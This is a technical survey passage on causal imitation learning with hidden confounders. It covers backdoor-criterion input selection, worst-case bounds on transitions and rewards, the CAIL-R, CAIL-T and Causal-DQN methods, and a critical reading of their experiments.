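*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the sequential π-backdoor criterion, the graphical test for inputs that make copying safe. This criterion is too weak for inverse reinforcement learning, which must evaluate new policies, whereas copying only has to preserve the distribution that the expert produced. The paper therefore also requires the sets of inputs to be minimal, meaning that removing any variable would make the test fail. It calls this condition the minimal imitation backdoor.

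An example in both papers has two actions, x1 and x2, and two covariates, v1 and v2. The imitator sees v1 before choosing x1 and v2 before choosing x2. Both actions and v2 affect the outcome y, x1 may affect v2, and v2 influences the expert's choice of x2. Two-headed arrows connect x2 with v2, v2 with v1, and v1 with y. Copying x1 given v1 and x2 given v2 passes the test. But x1 doesn't need v1 as an input, because no hidden variable affects x1, so the minimal input sets are {} for x1 and {v2} for x2.

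For any policy that uses only these inputs, the log determines the distribution of the outcome:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ over x1, x2, v2 of P(y | x1, x2, v2) · P(v2 | x1) · π1(x1) · π2(x2 | v2).

The first two factors are recorded frequencies, and the last two are the policy's rules. Longer sequences add two factors to the formula for each additional decision.

If the imitator lets x1 depend on v1, the log no longer determines the result. Suppose that the recorded v1, v2, x1 and x2 look like four independent coin flips and that y = x1 ⊕ v1 in every record. Two models that fit the diagram produce this log, with U1, U2 and U3 as hidden fair coins:

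| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | U3 | U1 ⊕ U3 |
| v2 | a separate coin flip | U1 ⊕ U2 |
| Expert's x1 | a separate coin flip | a separate coin flip |
| Expert's x2 | a separate coin flip | U2 |
| y | x1 ⊕ U3 | x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ v2 ⊕ U3 |
| Average y if the imitator sets x1 = ¬v1 and flips a coin for x2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Judging from the log, setting x1 = ¬v1 appears to always succeed. In Model B this is true only while the expert chooses x2, because x2 ⊕ v2 then equals U1 and completes v1. A policy that uses only the minimal inputs averages 0.5 in both models, which matches the formula.

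The extra input v1 causes the problem through the path x2 ↔ v2 ↔ v1 ↔ y. Both v2 and v1 are colliders on this path, so conditioning on v2 alone leaves it blocked at v1, but a formula that conditions on the inputs of both actions opens it. If x1 had needed v1 because the expert's x1 responded to it, the path x2 ↔ v2 ↔ v1 → x1 → y would have made {v2} fail the test for x2. The test doesn't detect a superfluous input, so the sets have to be minimal.

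Once some set of inputs satisfies the criterion, the imitator can find a minimal set in a polynomial number of steps by dropping one input at a time for as long as the criterion still holds. But minimal sets exist only where a clone could already match the expert, so the method offers a chance of surpassing the expert only in those cases. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a wider search over all policies whose outcome distribution is identifiable in the diagram. Ruan and colleagues also developed this search.

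### The minimax program and its two versions

With the outcome distribution in hand, the imitator solves

ν* = min over π, max over R in 𝓡, of Σ over y of R(y) · [P(y) − P(y | do(π))],

where π uses only the minimal inputs. This is the contest from the first section, with outcomes in place of state-action pairs. In this form y is a list of recorded features, such as distance and speed, and only the function that turns them into a reward is unknown. Ruan and colleagues also treat a y that is missing from the log. They then use the average reward for each combination of actions and inputs, so the imitator must know a family that contains that function.

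If ν* is negative, the imitator is guaranteed to outperform the expert whichever reward function in 𝓡 is the true one. The program returns a policy and the reward function least favourable to it, but this function need not resemble what the expert was trying to achieve.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on the assumed family of reward functions. The reward is 1 if a driver's action x differs from a traffic variable z and 0 otherwise, but the driver chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. The imitator knows that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz with 0 < α < γ. Compared with x = 0, choosing x = 1 therefore raises the reward by α when z = 0 and lowers it by γ − α when z = 1. So the imitator chooses x = ¬z and always earns 1, whereas a clone of the driver averages 0.5. However, the assumed inequalities alone determine the best action in each case, so the imitator would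 have chosen the same policy without any demonstrations.

Demonstrations matter more when outcomes have several features whose relative importance is unknown. The multiplicative-weights version of the method assumes that

R(y) = w1 φ1(y) + … + wk φk(y),

where the features φi are known and the weights are unknown, non-negative and add up to 1. More of any feature is therefore never worse. The problem becomes a matrix game in which the imitator mixes policies and an adversary mixes features. Each entry of the matrix is the amount by which one policy falls short of the expert on one feature.

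Suppose an expert driver scores 0.5 on progress and 0.5 on safety. Policy A scores 0.9 and 0.6, and policy B scores 0.4 and 1.0. Policy A alone improves both scores by at least 0.1. Using A two-thirds of the time and B one-third improves both by about 0.23, so ν* is about −0.23. To find such mixtures, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weights of the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. Finally, it averages the policies from all rounds.

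Causal GAIL allows any reward function, not just linear ones, but penalizes complexity. It trains a discriminator and a policy as ordinary GAIL does, except that the discriminator compares outcomes and the policy may use only the minimal inputs. Because the allowed rewards include the negative of every function, causal GAIL trains the policy only to match the expert unless the designer adds knowledge about the reward.

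Bareinboim and colleagues did this in a simulation based on the two-action diagram with v1 and v2. They rewarded causal GAIL for higher values of two of the five outcome features, because the true reward rises with both. In their results, causal GAIL outperformed the expert, a causal clone matched the expert, and the ordinary versions of both methods did worse than the expert.

The printed set-up does not support this interpretation. The true reward is the exclusive-or of all five features, so raising one of them lowers the reward as often as it increases it. The variable v1 is also one of the five features, although the diagram rules out a direct effect of v1 on the outcome. With the printed probabilities, the expert averages 0.565 and a perfect causal clone averages 0.583, so the clone does not match the expert exactly.

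### A sliding window for long tasks

A walking robot may make a thousand decisions in one episode. Its diagram then has thousands of nodes, and the input sets that FINDOX produces grow with every step. Tagor and colleagues replace these sets with a window covering the last k steps, which requires two assumptions.

The first assumption, bounded influence, is that none of a variable's extended parents lies more than k steps back. The extended parents are all the variables that can be reached from the variable along chains of two-headed arrows, using only variables no later than it in the order, plus everything with an arrow into them or into the original variable. The second assumption, time-homogeneity, is that the same functions generate every step, so the diagram looks the same wherever the window is placed.

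The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Build a short version of the task with k + 1 steps and draw its diagram.
2. Run FINDOX on that diagram, and stop with the answer "not imitable" if any action is left out.
3. Compute the inputs for each action in the short task.
4. Apply the same pattern to every step of the full task, leaving out anything more than k steps old.

Tagor and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold, the resulting sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion over the whole episode. In a March 2026 version of the paper, they limited only how many steps a single arrow may span. The July version gives an example in which this limit is not enough. In that example, hidden causes link each observation to the next, each action to the next, and the last observation to the reward. Conditioning on recent steps opens a path that runs back to an older action and forward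 again to the reward.

In this example, the hidden links form an unbroken chain to the start of the episode, so lengthening the window by one step only moves the open path one step further back. Only the full history blocks that path, contrary to the July version's claim that a window of k = 2 is enough. A disturbance that carries over from each step to the next therefore violates bounded influence for every fixed window. Tagor and colleagues argue that physics simulators naturally meet both assumptions because outside forces have brief effects, but the effect of a wind that blows steadily throughout an episode would not be brief.

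### Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn

Tagor and colleagues feed inputs z from the window to two existing algorithms, SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) and IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), which they otherwise leave unchanged. Both algorithms learn a function Q(z, x) that estimates the total future reward after taking action x given z. They can also learn from stored transitions, whereas GAIL needs fresh runs of its current policy.

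SQIL avoids inferring a reward. It gives every recorded expert transition a reward of 1 and every transition from the imitator's own runs a reward of 0. It then moves Q(z, x) towards

r + γ · [Q(z', x') − η log π(x' | z')],

where z' is the next input, x' an action drawn from the current policy, and η the value placed on randomness. Repeated updates pass the reward backwards from each transition to those that lead to it. An action that returns the robot to the expert's route therefore gains value even if the expert never took it, which helps the imitator recover from the drift that ruins clones.

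IQ-Learn also learns Q directly, and the implied reward is Q(z, x) − γV(z'), where V is the value of an input under the current policy. In the original algorithm, training raises this reward on the expert's transitions. The formula that Tagor and colleagues print instead minimises the square of the reward there, pushing it towards zero. A Q of zero everywhere would make this term zero whatever the expert did, so the formula probably does not fully describe what the experiments used.

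### The confounded mazes

Tagor and colleagues tested eight algorithms on simulated robots that must reach a goal in a maze. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has up to 1,000 steps, and a hidden wind pushes it. The expert knows which way the robot's body faces, while the imitator instead has a compass whose needle is deflected by the wind. In the HumanoidMaze tasks, a two-legged robot has up to 2,000 steps, tremors shake the ground, and a vibration sensor reading replaces the body's velocity.

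The compass reading depends on the robot's orientation and on the wind, and it influences nothing else. The expert's action depends on the orientation, and the reward depends on the wind. Two arrowheads therefore meet at the compass, and conditioning on it opens the path

action ← orientation → compass ← wind → reward.

The causal versions leave the compass or vibration sensor out of their inputs, and the ordinary versions use it. After training, the experimenters changed the distribution of the wind or tremors and measured how often each robot reached the goal:

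| Success rate | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 0% |
| AntMaze, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 10.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| HumanoidMaze, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

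Causal cloning performs worse as routes get longer. On the large ant maze, where a successful run takes about 700 steps, the clone follows the expert's path at first, then drifts into places the demonstrations don't cover. Causal GAIL has to find the whole route by exploration before the discriminator can provide a useful training signal for the later parts, and it learns to navigate only about two-thirds of that maze.

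In the March version, Causal SQIL's average success rate over the four tasks is 91.4% of the expert's average. The figure is 89.7% for Causal IQ-Learn, 73.8% for causal cloning, 40.3% for causal GAIL (44.2% using the success rates in the July version) and 5.6% for the best ordinary method. This way of averaging gives most weight to the easier mazes. If each maze counts equally, Causal SQIL scores 93%, but Causal IQ-Learn drops to 75%, slightly behind causal cloning at 76%.

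The large humanoid maze accounts for the difference, and its results are mostly noise. The expert reaches the goal in only 7% of runs there. Causal SQIL's 8% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it can't be distinguished from the 5% for an ordinary clone that uses the misleading sensor. Without that maze, the two new algorithms each average about 86% of the expert's success rate and causal cloning averages 64%, so the evidence for the new algorithms' advantage on long routes comes from the other three mazes.

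The imitators that surpassed the expert also did so by small margins. Causal SQIL led by 3.1 points on the medium ant maze, a little over twice the standard error, and Causal IQ-Learn's 3-point lead on the large ant maze is within the noise. The standard errors are the size expected from about 1,000 test runs, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

Tagor and colleagues also varied the length of the history window on the large ant maze, and 1 to 10 steps worked best. Most methods did much worse with no history. At 100 steps, the Q-learning methods' performance collapsed because there were too many inputs, but cloning's did not. The ordinary versions seem to have used only the current observation, so they may have lacked this history in addition to having the bad sensor. The two versions performed about equally during training, which suggests that the sensor accounts for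 most of the later gap.

The theory covers these tasks only in part. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the orientation violates the condition for imitability. Applied strictly, their algorithm would stop at its second step and report that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. The causal imitators succeeded because position, joint angles and velocities contain enough information to navigate. The experiments therefore show that a good choice of inputs helps even without a guarantee, but they don't test the guarantee.

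Choosing the inputs was also unusually easy. The experimenters built one misleading sensor into each environment and supplied a diagram that identified it. The causal methods only had to discard that sensor's reading, which plays no part in the robot's movement or the expert's decisions. An engineer who distrusted the compass could have done the same without a diagram. The choice can be harder with an ordinary robot, because the same sensor may be partly misleading and partly indispensable.

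### Failures that appear only after a shift

The ordinary and causal versions earned nearly the same returns while the wind had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, and the ordinary ones sometimes did better because the compass contains information about the orientation. The ordinary versions' returns collapsed when the wind's distribution changed. A developer who tests an imitator only under the conditions of the demonstrations may therefore miss the problem. The maze results also combine confounding with a change of environment, whereas the imitator in the two-action example fails without such a change.

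Tagor and colleagues separate the two effects in a small example that they solve exactly. A traveller at a junction chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed one, which succeeds only in calm weather. The wind blows 25% of the time in the log, so the two routes are equally good, and the expert takes the one it is facing. It faces the sheltered route two-thirds of the time. The imitator can't see which way the expert faces, but it has a compass whose reading flips when the wind blows. Later, the wind blows 75% of the time.

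| Policy | Success in the log's wind | Success in the later wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Copies the expert's frequencies, ignoring the compass | 75% | 58% |
| Always takes the expert's more frequent route | 75% | 75% |
| Copies the expert's frequencies given the compass | 72% | 52% |
| Always takes the route the compass indicates | 69% | 40% |

An imitator that uses the compass loses 3 to 6 points even before the wind changes, because it tends to choose the exposed route when the wind is blowing. A gap of that size would be easy to miss in an experiment with noisy evaluations. After the wind changes, the gap relative to the expert widens to between 7 and 19 points.

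The policy that always takes the sheltered route beats the expert in the later wind, and Tagor and colleagues compare this with the mazes, where their imitators sometimes surpassed the expert. In this example, the policy beats the expert by luck. If the expert had faced the exposed route two-thirds of the time, the same rule would always have chosen that route and succeeded only 25% of the time in the later wind, compared with 42% for the expert.

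Existing methods for making clones robust do not solve the problem. Many of them reweight the recorded observations or train for the worst case over a range of weightings. Tagor and colleagues prove that in the junction example all these methods return the policy that follows the compass. That policy picks the expert's most frequent action for each combination of junction and compass reading, so reweighting the combinations cannot favour another action. A sequence model trained on longer histories would also keep the compass, because the compass helps to predict the expert's actions in the log. The imitator should discard the compass because the wind both deflects the needle and affects success, which the imitator has to learn from the diagram.

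## Bounds for dynamics and rewards that cannot be identified

All the methods so far rely on outside knowledge that either identifies the effects of some policies or makes it unnecessary to know them. Often no such knowledge exists, and a new hidden variable affects each action and what follows it, with no recorded variable that blocks its influence or serves as a proxy for it. The demonstrations still rule out some values of the transition probabilities and rewards, because they show what happened whenever the expert took a given action. Partial identification computes the range of values that remain possible. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan and colleagues apply it to imitation and look for policies that match the expert whichever of those values are true.

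### Bounds on transitions and rewards

Divide all visits to a state s into those in which the expert would choose x, which make up a share P(x | s), and the rest. If the imitator sets the action to x, nothing changes in the first group, so s' follows with the observed frequency P(s' | s, x). In the second group the expert would have done something else, and the log contains no information about what x would have led to. With q for the unknown probability of s' in that group,

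P(s' | s, do(x)) = P(x | s) · P(s' | s, x) + [1 − P(x | s)] · q.

Setting q to 0 gives the lower limit of the interventional transition probability, and setting it to 1 gives the upper limit:

P(x | s) · P(s' | s, x) ≤ P(s' | s, do(x)) ≤ P(x | s) · P(s' | s, x) + 1 − P(x | s).

In the two-action example the expert takes each action half of the time.

| | Observed | Lower limit | True value | Upper limit |
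|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(good) for x = 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| P(good) for x = 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The width of the range is 1 − P(x | s), which does not depend on the number of demonstrations. More data would improve the estimates of 0.84 and 0.5 but give no information about q. The range is narrow for actions that the expert takes often. If the expert takes an action in 90% of visits to s, the range has a width of 0.1. An action that the expert never takes could have any effect.

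These bounds never show that one action is better than another. The lower limit for x is at most P(x | s), and the upper limit for a different action x' is at least 1 − P(x' | s). Since P(x | s) and P(x' | s) sum to at most 1, the lower limit for x can't exceed the upper limit for x'. The ranges for any two actions therefore overlap or touch, even if one action succeeded every time the expert took it and the other always failed.

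The same reasoning applies to a reward y scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let R̃(s, x) be the average reward the expert received for taking action x in state s, which Ruan and colleagues call the nominal reward. If an imitator sets the action to x in s, its average reward R(s, x) lies between P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) and P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) + 1 − P(x | s). Demonstrations normally omit rewards, so R̃ is known only to belong to a family 𝓡 of functions. R is therefore uncertain both because R̃ could be any function in 𝓡 and because R can differ from R̃ within these bounds.

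Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti compute tight bounds on a related quantity, the probability that a recorded step would have turned out differently under another action. That probability can remain uncertain even when the interventional transitions are known exactly.

### The impossibility theorem

If the hidden variable affects the action, the reward and the next state, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. Ruan and colleagues prove this for any log in which every combination of states, actions and rewards has a positive probability. For each such log, they construct a process that would have produced the same log, but where every policy based on the recorded state earns less than the expert from every starting state.

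For a single decision, the proof takes one step. Let every reward equal its lower limit, so that R(s, x) = P(x | s) · R̃(s, x). In state s the two parties then earn on average

Expert: Σ over x of P(x | s) · R̃(s, x)

Imitator: Σ over x of π(x | s) · P(x | s) · R̃(s, x).

Each term in the imitator's sum has the extra factor π(x | s), which is at most 1 and can equal 1 for only one action. The imitator therefore earns less than the expert whenever the expert earned positive reward from at least two actions.

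If the good outcome in the two-action example has a reward of 1, the expert earns 0.42 + 0.31 = 0.73. In the worst case, an imitator earns 0.42 by always choosing x = 1, 0.31 by always choosing x = 0, and something in between by mixing them. This case would arise if the expert were a physician who could tell which of two drugs would help each patient. Drug 1 would cure 42% of patients, drug 0 would cure a different 31%, and neither would help the remaining 27%. An imitator that couldn't tell the patients apart would cure at most 42%, by giving everyone drug 1.

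For longer tasks, Ruan and colleagues work backwards from the last step. In their worst case, whenever the imitator's action differs from the one the expert would have taken, the reward is 0 and the next state is the one with the lowest value. This is consistent with the log because the log only contains actions the expert chose.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every process that fits the log, and an imitator may do much better under the real process. In the two-action example, the best imitator reaches the good state 70% of the time under the real process, only three percentage points less than the expert. The theorem also doesn't apply if the expert always takes the same action in each state. Then P(x | s) = 1 for that action, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and copying the action matches the expert's performance.

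### CAIL-R, for a confounded reward

Ruan and colleagues next ask whether a guarantee is possible if the hidden variable affects only one of the two outcomes. In their slippery-road example, the expert's diagram has a two-headed arrow between x and y but not between x and s'. The log therefore gives the correct transition probabilities, so the imitator can compute how often any policy would visit each state and is uncertain only about the reward.

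Their method assumes the lowest reward that the bounds allow. With ρE(s) and ρπ(s) for the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the imitator visit state s, the program is

ν* = min over π, max over R̃ in 𝓡, of Σ over s, x of R̃(s, x) · P(x | s) · [ρE(s) − π(x | s) · ρπ(s)].

The first part of the sum is the expert's return if R̃ is the nominal reward, and the second is the imitator's lowest possible return. If ν* ≤ 0, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. If ν* is positive, the program still produces a policy, but without that guarantee.

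CAIL-R solves a version of this program by modifying GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator D that tries to recognise the expert's state-action pairs. The discriminator now learns to raise

E(expert)[log D(s, x)] + E(π)[P(x | s) · log(1 − D(s, x))],

and the policy learns to lower the second term. Standard GAIL lacks the weight P(x | s), which an implementation can estimate from the log by supervised learning. A pair that looks like the expert's now helps the policy more if the expert often takes that action in that state. CAIL-R therefore tends to favour common actions, about which the bounds are most informative.

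The bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the family in the GAIL version contains every real-valued function, and the lower bound can fail when rewards are negative. If the expert receives −1 for every action, multiplying this reward by P(x | s) gives the imitator a supposed worst case above −1, although its reward could be lower than that.

### When CAIL-R's guarantee can hold

Whether ν* can be zero or less depends on 𝓡, and Ruan and colleagues don't say which families allow it. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, starts from the simplest case. Suppose that 𝓡 contains a function that equals a positive constant c for every state and action. Both ρE and ρπ add up to 1/(1 − γ) over all states, so the gap for this function is

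c · Σ over s of ρπ(s) · [1 − Σ over x of π(x | s) · P(x | s)].

The inner sum is an average of the frequencies P(x | s), so it can't exceed the frequency of the expert's most frequent action in s. The bracket is therefore positive in every state where the expert's choices are random given the state. If no action makes up more than 90% of the expert's choices in any state, the gap is at least 10% of the expert's return, whatever the imitator does.

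A constant R̃ does not imply that all policies are equally good, because R̃ describes only what the expert earned. The log would be the same even if the imitator earned nothing in the cases where the expert would have acted differently.

Unless the policy can stay in states where the expert always takes the same action, a guarantee therefore requires a family that excludes positive constants. GAIL's family of all real-valued functions includes them, so without a penalty on large rewards the gap would grow without limit as c increases. CAIL-R penalises complicated reward functions, which keeps the training objective finite but doesn't restore the guarantee.

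Other functions can cause the same problem. Per visit to s, the expert earns the sum of P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) over all actions, while the imitator is guaranteed at most the largest term of that sum. It loses what the expert earned from the other actions and, with a single decision, cannot make up for the loss. In the two-action example, ν* is 0.73 − 0.42 = 0.31 even if the imitator knows R̃ exactly. The program also picks x = 1, whose lower limit is higher than the other action's but whose true value is lower.

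In a longer task, the imitator can compensate by visiting rewarding states more often than the expert does. In an example from Ruan and colleagues' appendix, there are two states, A and B, and nearly all of the reward comes from action 1 in state A. The expert takes that action in 62% of visits to A and is rewarded 81% of the times it does. An imitator that always takes action 1 in A is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.5002 per visit, close to the expert's 0.5004, because the expert earned almost nothing from the other action. In state B, the imitator can take action 0, which leads back to A 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the expert's mixture of actions.

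With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that takes action 1 in A and action 0 in B earns at least 2.81, while the expert earns 2.63. If 𝓡 contains only the true R̃, then ν* is about −0.18 and the guarantee holds. So the guarantee can hold when every function in 𝓡 concentrates the reward, measured from the lowest possible reward, on roughly one action per state, and the imitator can reach the rewarding states often enough to offset any losses. A designer who knows only that the reward lies between 0 and 1 can't use the theorem.

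In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study reward ambiguity when there are no hidden confounders, and also recommend choosing against the worst reward that fits the available feedback. They call the worst-case loss that remains after the best such choice the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task, a measure similar to ν*. If it is too large, they advise collecting more feedback, such as comparisons between trajectories, or accepting a weaker guarantee. In the two-action example, feedback that reveals only R̃ would still leave ν* at 0.31, because the remaining uncertainty comes from confounding.

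### CAIL-T, for confounded transitions

In the hospital example of Ruan and colleagues, the two-headed arrow connects x and s' instead. The imitator can use R without correction but doesn't know how its actions will change the patient's condition. The program therefore takes the worst case over the transitions as well:

ν* = min over π, max over R in 𝓡, max over T in 𝓣, of Σ over s, x of R(s, x) · [P(x | s) · ρE(s) − π(x | s) · ρπ(s; T)].

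The set 𝓣 contains every table of transition probabilities that respects the bounds and has rows that sum to 1. ρπ(s; T) is how often the policy would visit s under T. As before, the policy matches the expert if ν* ≤ 0.

CAIL-T alternates between four steps:

1. It estimates the value of each state under the current policy and the discriminator's current reward.
2. It builds the worst transitions from each state and action by giving every next state its lower limit, except the one with the lowest value, which gets all the remaining probability.
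3. It runs the current policy in this simulated worst case and trains the discriminator to tell the resulting state-action pairs from the expert's.
4. It improves the policy against the discriminator, as in standard GAIL.

In the two-action example, if the good state has the higher value, then in the worst case x = 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.42 and to the bad state with probability 0.58. For x = 0, these worst-case probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69.

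Rewards that depend on reaching a particular state cause a problem for CAIL-T, but a constant reward does not, because its sum over an episode is the same whichever states the imitator visits. If the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere, the expert reaches that state 73% of the time, while the imitator can guarantee reaching it at most 42% of the time, so ν* is 0.31γ.

The guarantee can hold if the imitator gains enough from the action itself. Suppose that x = 0 also gives an immediate reward of 1, which the expert receives only half of the time. An imitator that always chooses x = 0 gains 0.5 more immediate reward than the expert, but in the worst case it reaches the good state 42 percentage points less often. It still matches the expert if the discounted value of the good state is at most 0.5/0.42, or about 1.19 times the immediate reward. The designer has to know this limit in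 advance because the demonstrations don't contain the reward.

### What the experiments show

Ruan and colleagues illustrate the impossibility theorem with 1,000 random processes that have two states, two actions and two possible rewards. Every imitator did worse than the expert in all of them, and the gap was rarely as small as 0.5. This result would be surprising if they had scored the policies in randomly drawn environments, because some experts would have made poor choices and done worse than a policy based on the state alone.

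The one process they describe in full for this test suggests an explanation. They report that the imitator's return there was 1.9019 below the expert's. A policy that always takes the first action falls short by almost the same amount, 1.901, in the worst-case process with a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers probably scored the imitators in worst-case processes like the one from their proof, where failure is certain. If so, the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often confounding causes imitators to fail in practice.

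The driving experiment tested CAIL-R. The state contained the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the distance between them, and the action was to accelerate or slow down. The reward combined safety, comfort and efficiency. CAIL-R earned higher average returns over 100 trajectories than behavioural cloning and standard GAIL did with the same inputs. This shows that the weighting helped in that environment, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because Ruan and colleagues don't report ν* or say which restrictions on the reward would have made it negative.

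For the example with states A and B, they also report that CAIL-R did best and that the clone and GAIL did worse than the expert. The calculation above explains why. If each reward takes its lower limit, the clone earns 1.63 and the expert earns 2.63, because the clone takes an action worth almost nothing on 38% of its visits to A. CAIL-R's guarantee can hold in this kind of environment.

The medical experiment tested CAIL-T on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. The state described the patient's health, such as whether the heart rate had long been high. The action was whether to give a medicine, and the reward represented the physician's aims, such as preventing death. CAIL-T did best, and neither cloning nor standard inverse reinforcement learning matched the expert.

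The demonstrations came from real patients, but the learned policies were tested only in simulation. The simulation relies on assumptions about what would have happened under treatments that the physicians didn't choose, because the log doesn't contain that information. The result therefore shows that CAIL-T works under those assumptions, but not that it would benefit patients.

### Limiting the strength of confounding

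The bounds are wide because they allow the hidden variable to determine the expert's action completely. A sensitivity model assumes a limit on its influence. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a parameter Γ for this limit. Knowing u may multiply or divide the odds that the expert takes x in s by at most Γ:

1/Γ ≤ odds of x given s and u / odds of x given s ≤ Γ.

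At Γ = 1, the hidden variable does not influence the action. As Γ grows, the ranges approach the bounds of Ruan and colleagues.

The calculation weights each record by 1/P(x | s, u), as in the earlier adjustment for a recorded confounder, but u is now unknown, so the weights are too. If P(x | s) is 0.5 and Γ is 2, then P(x | s, u) lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and each weight between 1.5 and 3. (Kallus and Zhou's printed formulas swap the two limits.) In the two-action example, records with x = 1 and a bad outcome make up 8% of the log, so they contribute between 0.12 and 0.24 after weighting. The weighted total for x = 1 must be 1, so the probability of the good state lies between 0.76 and 0.88. For x = 0, the limits on the weights of the good outcomes also affect the bounds.

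| Γ | P(good) for x = 1 | P(good) for x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| 9 (the true strength) | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| No limit | 0.42 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.81 |

Setting Γ = 2 leads to two wrong conclusions. The true odds ratio is 9, because the expert takes x = 1 with odds of 9 to 1 when U = 1 and even odds overall. At Γ = 2, the ranges no longer overlap, so x = 1 looks clearly better. Its lower limit of 76% also exceeds the expert's 73%, so an imitator that used these ranges in CAIL-T would obtain a false guarantee of beating the expert. The range for x = 1 doesn't include the true value of 60% until Γ reaches 4.

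The log can't determine Γ, so the analyst has to choose it from knowledge of how the expert makes decisions. An analyst who is unsure can at least report the value of Γ above which a conclusion no longer holds. Here both the preference for x = 1 and the guarantee disappear once Γ exceeds 2.375. Anyone who thinks the hidden variable could multiply the expert's odds by more than this factor has reason to doubt both.

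Kallus and Zhou's earlier paper, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), used such limits to choose a policy for a single decision. In a case study, they learned policies from the Women's Health Initiative's confounded observational data and evaluated them on unconfounded data from its simultaneous clinical trial. For various assumed treatment effects, the robust method could improve on a baseline, whereas learning without correcting for confounding did harm.

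Repeated decisions are harder because the errors in the weights multiply across steps. If each weight can be too high by a factor of 1.5, the product over ten steps can be too high by a factor of about 58. Rawat describes an analysis of sepsis care and of a trial with autistic children in which conclusions still held at a Γ above 5 when only one decision was confounded. When every decision was confounded, the bounds were already uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5. That analysis defines Γ somewhat differently, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the table.

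Kallus and Zhou avoid multiplying the weights by working with long-run frequencies. For a given policy π, they look for w(s), the ratio between how often π would visit s and how often s occurs in the log. These ratios have to be consistent with each other, because the visits to a state must equal the flow into it from all states:

w(k) = average of w(s) · π(x | s) / P(x | s, u) over the recorded transitions into k.

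Each choice of weights within the limits gives a set of ratios, and each set gives an average reward. The bounds are the highest and lowest of these rewards. Kallus and Zhou prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is the average reward of some process that fits the data and the assumptions. Computing the bounds is a difficult optimisation, so for larger problems they use an approximate search, which may miss the highest or lowest reward.

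The method requires w to be the same for every value of u. This holds if the process draws u afresh at every step. Kallus and Zhou say it also holds if u is fixed for each individual, but this is not true in general. For example, if a treatment changes the condition of only some patients, a new policy changes how often those patients are in each state, but not how often the others are.

In a test with two states, the expert took an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on u, an odds ratio of 3. With Γ set to 3, the bounds contained the true value for every transition table tested. In a second test, an agent crossed a nine-cell grid in a hidden wind, and the estimated bounds converged as the recordings grew from 250 to 10,000 steps. These tests confirm that the calculation works when the limit Γ is correct.

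The method evaluates a given policy but doesn't search for the best one. It also requires the reward for each recorded state. If the demonstrations don't include rewards, an imitator would have to repeat the calculation for every function in 𝓡.

### Worst-case value learning from recorded rewards

If the log does include rewards, an imitator can look directly for the policy with the best worst case. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the equation

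Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · [R̃(s, x) + γ · Σ over s' of P(s' | s, x) · V(s')] + [1 − P(x | s)] · [a + γ · min over s' of V(s')],

where V(s) is the largest Q(s, x) over all actions and a is the lowest possible reward. The first bracket covers the cases in which the expert would also have taken x. The second assumes that otherwise the imitator gets the lowest reward and lands in the worst state. Solving the equation gives a lower limit on the best return obtainable from each state and action, even if the hidden variable affects both rewards and transitions.

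The equation guarantees a minimum return but not that the return matches the expert's, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the two-action example, with the good outcome as the reward, it gives lower bounds of 0.42 for x = 1 and 0.31 for x = 0. The imitator therefore chooses x = 1, which guarantees a success rate of at least 42%. Its actual success rate is 60%, although x = 0 would have achieved 70%.

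Li and colleagues build the equation into the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q. Their version, Causal-DQN, learns from the expert's recorded steps and uses each one to update the estimates for every action. The action that the expert took gets the usual target, based on the recorded reward and next state. The other actions get the worst-case target, for which the algorithm samples possible next states and takes the one with the lowest estimated value.

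They tested it on twelve Atari games. A trained expert saw the whole screen, while the learners saw a version with parts masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. The expert plays the ball to the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look more effective in the masked recordings than they are.

| Learner | Average score (random play = 0, expert = 1) |
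|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | 1.04 |
| DQN trained by playing with the masked screen | 0.13 |
| DQN trained on the expert's steps | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory, trained on the expert's steps | 0.09 |

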